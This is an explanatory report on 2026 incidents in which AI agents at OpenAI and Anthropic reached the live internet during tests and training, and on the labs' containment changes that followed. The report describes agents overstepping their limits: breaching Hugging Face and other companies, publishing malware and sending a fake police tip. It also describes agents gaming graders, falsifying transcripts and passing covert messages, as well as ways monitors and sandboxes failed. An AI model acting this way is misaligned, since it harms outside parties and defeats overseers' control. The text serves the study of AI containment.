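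Much of this effort was wasted even from the agents' point of view. They had worked out how to derive their flags within hours of setting up the board, but they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. OpenAI's first disclosure said the agents were hunting for test solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. The impossible tasks mattered on either account. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

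### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI system that the company had detected and contained earlier that week. Hugging Face didn't know whose model it was. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity connected with the package service. By then the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own systems, and that day they gained administrator control of a research cluster. About five and a half hours after the alert, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, but Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. Willison,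 a programmer, reconstructed this timeline from a talk by OpenAI.

In its first disclosure, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is accurate only for part of it. The agents' actions inside OpenAI triggered the alert, but by the company's account, those actions played no part in the chain of events that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had stopped that attack and announced it publicly before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

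The accounts disagree on several dates:

- **Start of the attack.** OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions from 9 July to 13 July. It starts earlier because it includes the agents' first moves on other parties' machines.
- **Rebuild of the package service.** The technical report gives 6 July, with a time of day. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the rebuild under 8 July.
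- **Start of the evaluations.** Wijk and colleagues write in one place that OpenAI started the experiments on 8 July and in another that the first agents in their data began on the evening of 7 July.
- **First requests to arbitrary outside addresses.** Entries in OpenAI's own event table support both 26 May and 4 June.

Most of these differences are small, but the starting point greatly changes the measured delay. OpenAI took eleven days to raise the alarm that led to a full response if we count from 8 July, and nearly eight weeks if we count from the first forbidden access in May.

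### How much of the account is independently checked

The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them computing credits they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the text. The researchers said that, except where noted, these cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions.

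Their findings are therefore stronger evidence than a self-report about what the agents did and why, but much weaker evidence about network limits. Their remit did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the earlier episodes in training, or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not confirm its claims. OpenAI is the only source for the account of the alert on 27 June and for the claim that the package service was the way out of the sandbox in May. Both are more believable because they reflect badly on the company.

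The researchers also had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They reported that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

### A second limit that failed, in September

OpenAI had tightened its controls by the time of the next known case. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on internet address lookups and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI reacted within days and stopped the run, and the harm was far smaller than in July. As in the Hugging Face incident, though, the agent got around a limit that was in place. This case happened during training, so the problem isn't confined to evaluations that ask a model to break into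 things.

### Access left open by mistake

Anthropic's three incidents looked similar but began with a simpler error. Anthropic ran the tests with Irregular, a company that builds hacking exercises for AI models. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to bypass any restrictions to get online.

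In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the Python Package Index. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

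The earliest of these cases dates from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, halted all its hacking evaluations that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next. When it published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face caught its intruders while they were still active, but hundreds of agents attacking at once are easier to spot than a single run that exploits a weak password.

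Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the network, since the path was open and nobody had checked it. The models' behavior is harder to excuse. Opus 4.7 recognized that the system was real in all four runs, but continued anyway. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then reasoned that it must still be in a simulation.

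Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic hacking incident on 9 September, and Anthropic made a further disclosure on 9 October. Meta and Google have also had such incidents during tests by Irregular. When several labs share a contractor, a single mistake in its setup can affect all of them, and no lab can find the mistake by inspecting only its own network.

### Access granted on purpose

Some of OpenAI's research runs were allowed to use the web through a cache, a service that fetches pages for the sandbox under central rules. On 13 May an agent in one of these runs tried to get a missing file from Hugging Face with a login token that a user had accidentally exposed. On 26 May other agents found six such tokens and used them to create a repository on the site and set up a relay there for further web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

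In the first of these steps, the agent used its web access to log in as someone else, which did not require breaking any network barrier. The relay is harder to classify, because the agents had built a route that the cache's rules may no longer have covered. In both cases, the agents started from access that OpenAI had given them.

UK AISI has reported on 122 of its own runs in which testers had switched on internet access. Wijk and colleagues cite that report as another example of agents improvising message boards, though with a different company's models.

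### Different failures, different remedies

A lab can easily find a connection left open by mistake by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before a run begins, or by reading the network logs during the run. Anthropic listed both checks among the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. A stronger sandbox would not have helped, because the models never had to break out of one.

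OpenAI's sandboxes would have passed the same check in July, because direct connections were blocked. The weak point was a shared service with its own outside connection. The remedy is to remove such services where possible, harden the ones that remain, and put a second barrier behind them that doesn't depend on the first. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and removed the package service from its research sandboxes. Better monitoring would have helped only if someone had also been prepared to stop a run in response to an ambiguous alert.

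Neither remedy fits a model that has internet access by design. The lab can withdraw the access and lose the realism it wanted, or it can limit what the agent does online, for example by letting it read pages but not upload files or use credentials it finds. It can also specify which systems are off limits. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet in its own cases. The Hugging Face incident gives reason to doubt that this is enough. The agents there were told to use only the intended flaw in the target program, and they discussed this constraint at length while working around it.

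A single incident can need more than one of these remedies. OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw to reach the internet in May, but they built the first message board with a password that OpenAI had given them. The repair on 6 July removed that password and closed the known hole, but within three days the agents had a new route out and a new way to leave messages. The underlying problem was that thousands of supposedly separate agents shared a service that could store what they wrote, and patching each hole after its discovery did not solve it.

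### What the reports leave out

Labs choose which cases to disclose and when. OpenAI acknowledged its role in the attack on Hugging Face a day after discovering it, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published the report a month later. Other cases took longer to emerge. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. A case involving a Medicare portal dates from June. OpenAI also said in its 28 July update that its models had accessed "a few accounts" in other evaluations, but it didn't name them.

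Such incidents also occur outside frontier labs. In October a research company's agents probed the website of Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress. Companies without a published safety framework may have little reason to report incidents publicly.

An investigation can also leave out the questions that matter most for containment. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the misbehavior came from particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover the last two questions. An investigation that covers all three could take weeks or months.

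The incidents are limited evidence about ordinary use because they happened in tests for which both OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI reports from its own preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and supporting software of its public products. This suggests that the July incident is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would attack infrastructure. The figure is much weaker evidence about the network limits, which failed even though they were switched on throughout.

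Agents can also falsify the transcripts. To fool the grader, some made a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found such entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. All of them looked like small trials, but the researchers acknowledged that more skillful falsification would have been harder to find. A lab that reconstructs an escape from the agent's own log needs a second record that the agent can't alter, such as a record of network traffic.

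Nobody has published a count of the runs in which a limit held. The closest figure comes from Anthropic, which reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six that led to unauthorized access, or about one in 23,500. This isn't a failure rate for a barrier, because Anthropic doesn't say in how many of those runs the connection was open or how often a model tried to use it. The OpenAI numbers are even harder to convert into a rate. About 1,200 agents out of tens of thousands joined the message board, but they were not independent trials, because an agent that found a way out could tell the others.

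## How OpenAI changed its limits on network access

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI decided task by task whether a model in training or testing could use the internet. By 23 October 2026, it had removed live internet access from the training of all its frontier models. The change took several pauses and rounds of rebuilding, which OpenAI described in its own posts. Nearly everything known about the change comes from those posts, and outsiders have had little chance to check it.

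### Task-by-task rules before July

OpenAI named outbound network controls as a basic safeguard well before the incident. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* (December 2025) lists them alongside access controls, hardened infrastructure and monitoring, but the list doesn't specify which connections the company closed.

In the post of 26 August 2026, OpenAI said that it disabled internet access "for some tasks" and gave models Artifactory, the package service described earlier, when they needed to install software. In the training runs of May and June, "many" environments had neither internet access nor communication between agents, which implies that others had one or both. For a fraction of its training samples, OpenAI also let an agent hand parts of its task to other agents and exchange messages with them.

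This arrangement let researchers give each task only the access it needed. It also meant that someone had to choose the right settings for every environment, and that environments with different settings could depend on the same package service. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident but missed the flaws in the package service.

### Pausing work and readmitting it

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused all frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the attack.

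| When | What OpenAI paused | What continued or returned |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the July incident | Frontier-model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use internet-connected tools | A restricted way to run code, then individual workloads after review |
| Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | RL training on the latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
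| Until 28 August | The largest planned frontier RL run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Agents searching OpenAI's research environment for weaknesses |

A pause is the most reliable form of containment while it lasts, because a model that isn't running can't reach anything, but it contains only the models it covers. OpenAI's two-week pause in August applied to models "intended for deployment", which made it narrower than the headlines suggested. The July attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest runs stayed on hold. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that the hold on its largest run ended on 28 August.

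On 18 August, OpenAI set out the requirements for work to resume. Stronger sandboxes were required for any workload that ran model-written code and for any software that a model could compromise through its output, which could include a grader that opens a file the model has produced. OpenAI designed the network controls so that a break-in at one workload or supporting service wouldn't by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. It also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds even when it doesn't need them. The strictest requirements applied to Astra, to OpenAI's cyber models and to all other cyber-related work. Safety and alignment research moved to the new environments first.

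Just over a month later, a research model in training gained limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS resolver, the server that translates website names into numerical addresses. One configuration error appears to have been enough, so either OpenAI hadn't yet applied its rule about single failures to that run, or the rule didn't work. The first explanation is possible because in August OpenAI described the controls as isolating "higher-risk and untrusted workloads" and was still moving other work.

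The pause that followed lasted 11 days, according to OpenAI's November account. The company used the time to have teams of agents look for weaknesses in its research environment and to fix what they found. Training and inference resumed on 1 October.

### The policy of 23 October

OpenAI published the new policy, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, three weeks after training had resumed. The policy covers the systems in which the company trains and evaluates its frontier models, and its central rule is that frontier training has no internet access. The rule matters mostly for RL, because in the earlier phase, pretraining, a model learns from text the company has already collected and doesn't take actions on websites.

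Agents still get the tools their training tasks require. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* lists browsers, computer-use tools (which let a model operate programs on a screen) and environments for running code. All of them run in a secure environment without a connection to the live internet. OpenAI authorizes which agents may communicate, and everything it hasn't approved is off limits. OpenAI previously switched the internet off for particular tasks, but now a researcher who wants a frontier model to train on the live internet would need an exception to a general rule.

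OpenAI wrote on X that the model had found a way "outside of this offline world", so the stored web was already in use when the model escaped on 20 September. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces the statement. Several news reports instead presented the policy as a response to the escape. The incident is therefore evidence about an early version of the policy, when OpenAI's rules barred the model from the internet but its network still had a way out.

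The pause mainly changed how OpenAI enforced the rule. The company fixed the flaws its agents had found, tightened network restrictions and set aside computing power for continuous attacks on its own defenses. The results of these attacks are now part of the safety cases OpenAI uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed.

The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes the barriers as restricted containers, virtual machines, network controls and monitoring tools. In November, OpenAI added that the network and cloud perimeters "cut the entire cluster off from the internet", so an agent that escapes its sandbox should face two more barriers. These barriers protect less if they all allow traffic to the same faulty service, because an agent could use that permitted route instead of breaking each barrier.

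### What the offline world contains

The offline world replaces the websites and applications that a model would otherwise reach over the internet. OpenAI describes it as "a vast set of indexed and cached web content", according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* on the technology news site Lowyat.NET. An agent can search the collection and read its pages without sending a request to the original websites, so it can't change anything on them.

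Stored copies work well for reading but are much less useful for practicing an online purchase or filling in a form, because a copy can't process the order or the form. OpenAI also uses simulated internet environments, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. It has a commercial reason to build them, since it sells agents such as Dots that browse the web and operate apps for customers. OpenAI wants models to learn those skills before they use real websites.

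A collection of pages that OpenAI fills in advance is safer than the cache that agents misused in May, which fetched pages from the live web on request. An agent's request to the collection does not need to leave the cluster. The system that imports new pages still needs the same protection as a store of software packages.

Missing pages can create a containment problem. However large the offline collection is, some tasks will need a page it doesn't have, and in May an agent first started looking for a way out because a file was missing. OpenAI is trying to address this in training by using graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If that works, a model that can't find a page will leave the task unfinished instead of trying to escape.

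Offline training could also teach models to assume that their actions affect nobody outside the training environment. That assumption is always correct while a model uses only stored or simulated websites. Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrongly assumed that it was in a simulation when it published its malicious package. Offline training might make that mistake more common once a model goes online, unless the lab also trains the model to act as if the websites were real. OpenAI has not reported this side effect.

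### Connections that remained

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reduced the routes through which models on its research machines might reach the internet, but at first kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engineers use metrics to check whether machines and training runs are working properly. Logs record what programs and agents do. Authentication confirms that a person or program has permission to use a system.

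Removing these services would close some possible ways out of the cluster but make the models harder to supervise. Without logs, for example, staff might not be able to reconstruct what an agent had done. But a service that accepts data from inside the cluster and sends it outside can itself become a way out. During OpenAI's tests, its agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. The company then patched software, tightened network restrictions and informed vendors.

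These connections are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's November description of an entire cluster cut off from the internet. The company may have closed them by then, or it may mean that models have no authorized route out while some supporting services still do. The second reading fits the standard OpenAI set in October, under which it must always be able to prevent a frontier model from gaining "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". A logging service that sends records to one fixed address would meet that standard as long as no agent could redirect it. But the package service was also supposed to have a single narrow purpose before the July attack, so an outside reviewer would want a list of every such connection.

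Communication between agents needs its own limit, because agents on the same cluster may be able to exchange messages without using the internet. OpenAI still trains some agents to work together on a task, so it limits communication to authorized agents rather than banning it. An agent assigned to work alone shouldn't be able to get help from one working on another task.

Stopping agents from communicating with each other is harder than blocking outside websites, because two agents can pass messages through almost anything they share. In July, agents encoded messages in directory names, and in OpenAI's later tests they used tiny timing differences in a processor's memory. OpenAI added checks for attempts to collaborate to its monitoring. It is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions, because some agents in July had treated a message from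 another agent as permission to continue an attack.

### When live access could return

OpenAI plans to continue offline training until improvements in its safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget noted that OpenAI didn't explain what those improvements would look like.

OpenAI can work on alignment and monitoring itself, but it also cites the security of internet infrastructure, which depends largely on the companies and volunteers who run the rest of the internet. Live access could return soon if better alignment or monitoring were enough, but it might never return if OpenAI waited for all of those other systems to be secure.

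A measurable condition would make the policy easier to judge. For example, OpenAI could require a certain number of red-team attempts without an escape, using models at least as capable as the one it wanted to connect. A fixed number has drawbacks, since OpenAI could meet it more easily with weak tests, and a more capable model might escape even if the testers could not. But under the current wording, OpenAI can restore access whenever it considers its safeguards good enough.

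### From research to use by staff and customers

On 18 November, OpenAI placed the training rule in a broader scheme with four layers of protection: restrictions on what models can access, monitoring, alignment, and system-level controls, which are protections in the software around a model. The company expects that any one layer may fail. The others should then prevent harm, limit it or alert someone in time to intervene.

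OpenAI divides a model's development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment. It depends most on sandboxing and monitoring during research, when it has the least evidence about a model's behavior. It has also built a "Control Room" that it says can stop further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction. A person or monitoring system has to give that instruction. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch.

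Once OpenAI employees start using a model for their work, they can let it reach more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and the company's internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more heavily on alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring. It looks in particular for attempts to bypass security restrictions, steal data or send sensitive information to unauthorized destinations. All internal deployments that use tools are now subject to monitoring.

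OpenAI uses this order because a model has to pass a safety review before it gets wider access. By then OpenAI has observed the model through training and evaluation, and employees need it to have real access to do real work. But most of the evidence about its behavior comes from an environment without the live internet. A model that behaves well with stored websites may behave differently when it finds a working password or a service that accepts its uploads. The first serious test of its behavior online could therefore come when it also has access to company systems.

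OpenAI had already had a problem during internal deployment in the summer. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes an unreleased model that ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment, then wrote new tests based on the failures it had observed, worked on the model's alignment and introduced monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions. Monitoring the sequence matters because each step can seem harmless on its own.

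Customers often choose the network settings for externally deployed models, as they do with Codex. OpenAI argues that research is different because models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. That is a reasonable basis for stricter limits in research, but it also means that the October policy does not assure customers that a model they use will stay offline.

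### Evaluations and smaller models

The July incident happened during an evaluation, so how the policy treats evaluations matters as much as how it treats training. OpenAI's October post covers both training and evaluation environments, but its clearest commitment concerns training. OpenAI considers live internet access unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", which implies that some evaluations may still use it.

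Some exceptions may be justified. For example, a lab can't fully test how a model handles unfamiliar websites using only stored copies. The case for caution is strongest in evaluations that switch off a model's safeguards. A convincing exception would specify what the model may reach, which safeguards stay on and who is watching the run, but the phrase "most evaluation" leaves out these details.

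OpenAI's statement on X applies to "all frontier models during training" but doesn't specify how capable a model must be to count as "frontier". The monitoring requirement from August covered RL training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI uses the same cutoff for network access, a less capable research model could still train with live internet access. Such a model would be less likely to break through a strong barrier, but it could still misuse a connection that OpenAI had deliberately given it.

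### What the changes cost

OpenAI has described the burden of its new security standards in general terms and published few figures. In August, it wrote that meeting the standards had required substantial engineering and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved employees from other work to security, safety and alignment. In November, it said its new requirements were slowing model releases.

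The best-known figure is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the inference it monitors. The percentage varies considerably between workloads. It doesn't measure the cost of disconnecting models from the internet, because a lab would have to pay for monitoring even if its models stayed online. By late October, OpenAI monitored all frontier RL runs and evaluations and internal Codex use, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

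The pauses also lost OpenAI time against competitors that kept training, though the company hasn't published an estimate of how far the 11-day September pause set it back. OpenAI has cited that pause as an example of a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. The company has an interest in emphasizing this disadvantage, because it supports its argument for shared rules.

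### The dispute over disconnecting models

Before OpenAI announced its October policy, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to putting an air gap around AI data centers. He told Fortune that it would effectively mean placing research teams inside the data centers, in Iowa or elsewhere. Researchers normally use these machines remotely, which an air gap would prevent. Adler doubted that the additional safety would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

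Adler takes the danger seriously. He co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that develops standards for controlling AI, and he has criticized the risks that labs' internal models pose to other people. He objects to the drawbacks of one method.

In September, an OpenAI security engineer made a different argument on X. The engineer posts anonymously, but OpenAI had confirmed that the person worked there. Nearly every post drew five to ten comments criticizing the company's sandboxes or asking why it didn't simply unplug its models. The engineer replied that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments. Every change can add a new dependency or mistake. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the engineer still considered secure sandboxing a tractable problem.

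The October policy partly answers both objections. OpenAI can remove a model's internet access without moving its researchers to Iowa if staff have a separate, protected way to reach the machines. The company had considered a similar distinction two years earlier. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) calls "airgap" an underspecified term and favors flexible network isolation that lets AI systems work offline. This costs less than a complete air gap but protects less, because any connection kept for staff or supporting services could have a flaw.

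The engineer was right that OpenAI couldn't solve the problem just by disconnecting its models from the internet. It had to build a substitute for the web, and a model still found a way out in September. But OpenAI resumed frontier training under the new rule, which is strong evidence that such training doesn't require live internet access. It is weaker evidence about how much effort the change took. The 11-day pause doesn't show how long the change took, because OpenAI had been strengthening its research environment for months and had built the offline world before the pause began.

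Much of the case for disconnecting models depends on who bears the risk. OpenAI chooses whether to connect its models and benefits from faster research, whereas Hugging Face had no say in the July tests. Fortune reported that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. In an interview with Transformer, Adler compared such accidents to a new airplane crashing during a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. A lab that weighs only its own delays against its own safety gains will leave out most of the harm to outsiders.

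Disconnection also works faster than supervision, because a closed connection stops the first request even if no monitor notices it. An alert might take 30 minutes, and OpenAI's August rules gave responders up to 30 more to rule out a false alarm before pausing a run. An agent could do a lot of damage in that hour.

Using an offline collection also benefits training. OpenAI reports that many of its models' simpler cheats involve finding answers on public websites. Models can't do this offline if OpenAI keeps the answers out of the collection, and an agent can't use a password it finds in a stored page without a live service to log in to.

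There is a strong case for keeping the most capable models off the live internet during RL, because an escape would mostly harm outsiders and OpenAI has found a workable substitute for much of what the models need. This doesn't prove that every model needs a complete air gap. Adler's concern about a company acting alone also carried less weight by October, because Anthropic had begun restricting live internet access for its newest models two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

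## Limits on network access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic announced its main cut in live internet access on 9 October 2026, two weeks before OpenAI announced its own. Anthropic's rule covers internal evaluations, while OpenAI's firmest rule covers training. Anthropic relies on other measures for training runs and for its employees' use of agents, and these may leave some connections open. Google, Meta and xAI are not publicly known to have adopted a comparable rule for any setting.

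### A closed cluster and an open test

Anthropic had been tightening its network controls for months before it discovered its incidents. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The Mythos models had become a likely target for well-resourced attackers, and employees were running agents at a scale the existing access controls weren't built for. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It also retired some shared internal services, the kind of weak point that OpenAI's agents exploited in July.

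About 150 Anthropic product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. ITPro presented this as one of the changes Anthropic was making after the incidents, but Anthropic says most teams had met the criteria by early summer, before the company knew that its models had broken into anything.

The effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic said on 30 July that its tests with Irregular ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. This separation protected Anthropic from its own models but did not protect the three organizations whose systems the models entered, because the tests ran in an outside environment with its own open connection.

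### Pauses and new safeguards over the summer

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon resumed internal tests, and outside partners were testing again by 31 August.

Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. If that configuration was wrong, little else kept the model off the internet. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and had pre-release models attack the software that runs its virtual machines. It also built a classifier, an automated filter that looks for signs that a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting online. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. Because the task has already ended, staff can't make the mistake OpenAI's staff made in June, when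 they received an alert and let the run continue.

Anthropic also searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. It found no case in which a model broke out of a sandbox built with the company's own tooling, but this finding doesn't cover evaluations that ran without the tooling. Models had used various configuration errors but had not compromised systems outside the sandbox by doing so.

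Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments (tasks with their tools and scoring) on pre-release models for several weeks. The company said the pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. It had to modify the monitoring classifier for use in training. If a blocked action simply lowers the score, RL favors actions the classifier misses, and the model can gradually learn to evade it.

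Most RL training had resumed by 31 August. Some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review, and others pending an updated classifier. Anthropic listed review and monitoring as conditions for resuming their use, but not disconnection from the internet.

### Duties of outside testers

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that all four cyber incidents Anthropic had found by September came from evaluations built by the same outside partner. Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The request would also apply to Irregular if it continues such tests.

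By default, a cyber evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection should be to the model's API, which programs use to send requests to the model. The API keys should stay outside the sandbox. Someone should verify this setup before every evaluation.

Anthropic also recommends that the tester have the model look for holes in the sandbox, first by examining its configuration and then by trying to escape. The model should be told to stop and report if it gets out, and people should supervise it closely. The escape attempt should be made without an internet connection, and ideally the whole exercise takes place inside a second sandbox. Using the model under test as the attacker makes the check as rigorous as that model's abilities allow. One failed escape proves little about an evaluation with thousands of runs, so Anthropic recommends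 testing the sandbox this way at length.

Testers should confirm that each challenge can be solved. An agent with an impossible task or an offline target will often look for another way to succeed, as OpenAI's agents did on ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved.

Anthropic wants every prompt to specify the permitted targets, actions and networks, and to phrase these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". In the tests with Irregular, the claim was false. An instruction still applies even if the connection turns out to be open.

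During the run, a monitor should follow the model's thinking, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves its permitted scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

When an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run in which the model goes beyond its declared scope. Such a review would now be required for the UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 misused access that the testers had given it. UK AISI was also building its own system to restrict when agents in its cyber tests can go online, along with real-time monitoring to block malicious agents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Because UK AISI tests models from more than one lab, those controls could protect outsiders even when the developer has set no rule.

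Anthropic's duties apply to cyber evaluations that partners run with their own tools, but not to customers who use models with the safeguards on. In its September report, Anthropic argued that the safeguards in its released products would have added a layer of defense that its incidents lacked. Partners who use Mythos 5 for other purposes also get it without cyber safeguards, and Anthropic was still developing practices for them at the end of August.

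The duties have some force because Anthropic can refuse to supply a model to a tester that won't agree to them, but it wrote most of them with "should" and a few with "ideally". The original error came from a misunderstanding between two companies that both thought the connection was closed. A tester's promise would not have prevented that, but checking the connection before each run probably would have.

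### The October cutoff

On 9 October, Anthropic extended its ban on live internet access to all internal evaluations. The ban had covered only some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal. Anthropic took some public evaluations offline, dropped others, and restricted what Claude can do with tools such as web fetch, which retrieves the page at a given address.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases behind the change, most of which didn't involve tests of hacking skill. For example, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server, and used it to run commands there and finish its calculations. Nobody had asked it to test the university's security. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the ones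 it reported in July and September, and the direct harm seems to have been small. But they undermine the earlier policy of disconnecting mainly the tests that looked dangerous, because a model can hack a website during a task unrelated to hacking.

The cutoff will last until Anthropic has established that its security and monitoring reliably catch this kind of behavior. Anthropic itself decides when it has met that condition, as OpenAI does with its own condition for restoring access. Anthropic's new tools blocked every reported case when it tried them, but it already knew about those cases.

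In one of them, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police system flagged the message as spam. Search Engine Journal reported that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and that the police department called the delay "unacceptable". Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms, so a monitor that looked only for violations of the instructions might have let the tip through even in real time.

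As of December 2026, Anthropic was not publicly known to have lifted the cutoff. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. With that access, METR could examine how Anthropic's evaluations connect to the internet and check whether the company is keeping to the cutoff, instead of relying on its posts. The announcement doesn't show that anyone has done so.

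### Training runs and employees' agents

Some press reports made the October rule sound broader than it was. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* first reports a restriction on "its Claude AI models" and doesn't say until the next sentence that it applies only to internal evaluations. Customers' versions of Claude can still use the web, and Anthropic announced no change to them.

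It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic's training runs can reach the live internet. The October cutoff was for evaluations. Anthropic's clusters block outbound traffic by default, which could keep most training offline, but the default allows exceptions, and Anthropic hasn't published a list of them. OpenAI adopted a similar default in 2024 and still had research runs with web access in 2026. Anthropic also says its training and evaluation sandboxes are typically isolated from its production systems, but that statement concerns internal systems, not public websites.

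Under its October plans for training, Anthropic is removing or fixing environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions, and extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The company is also searching transcripts from training environments for further cases, so the list of known incidents may grow.

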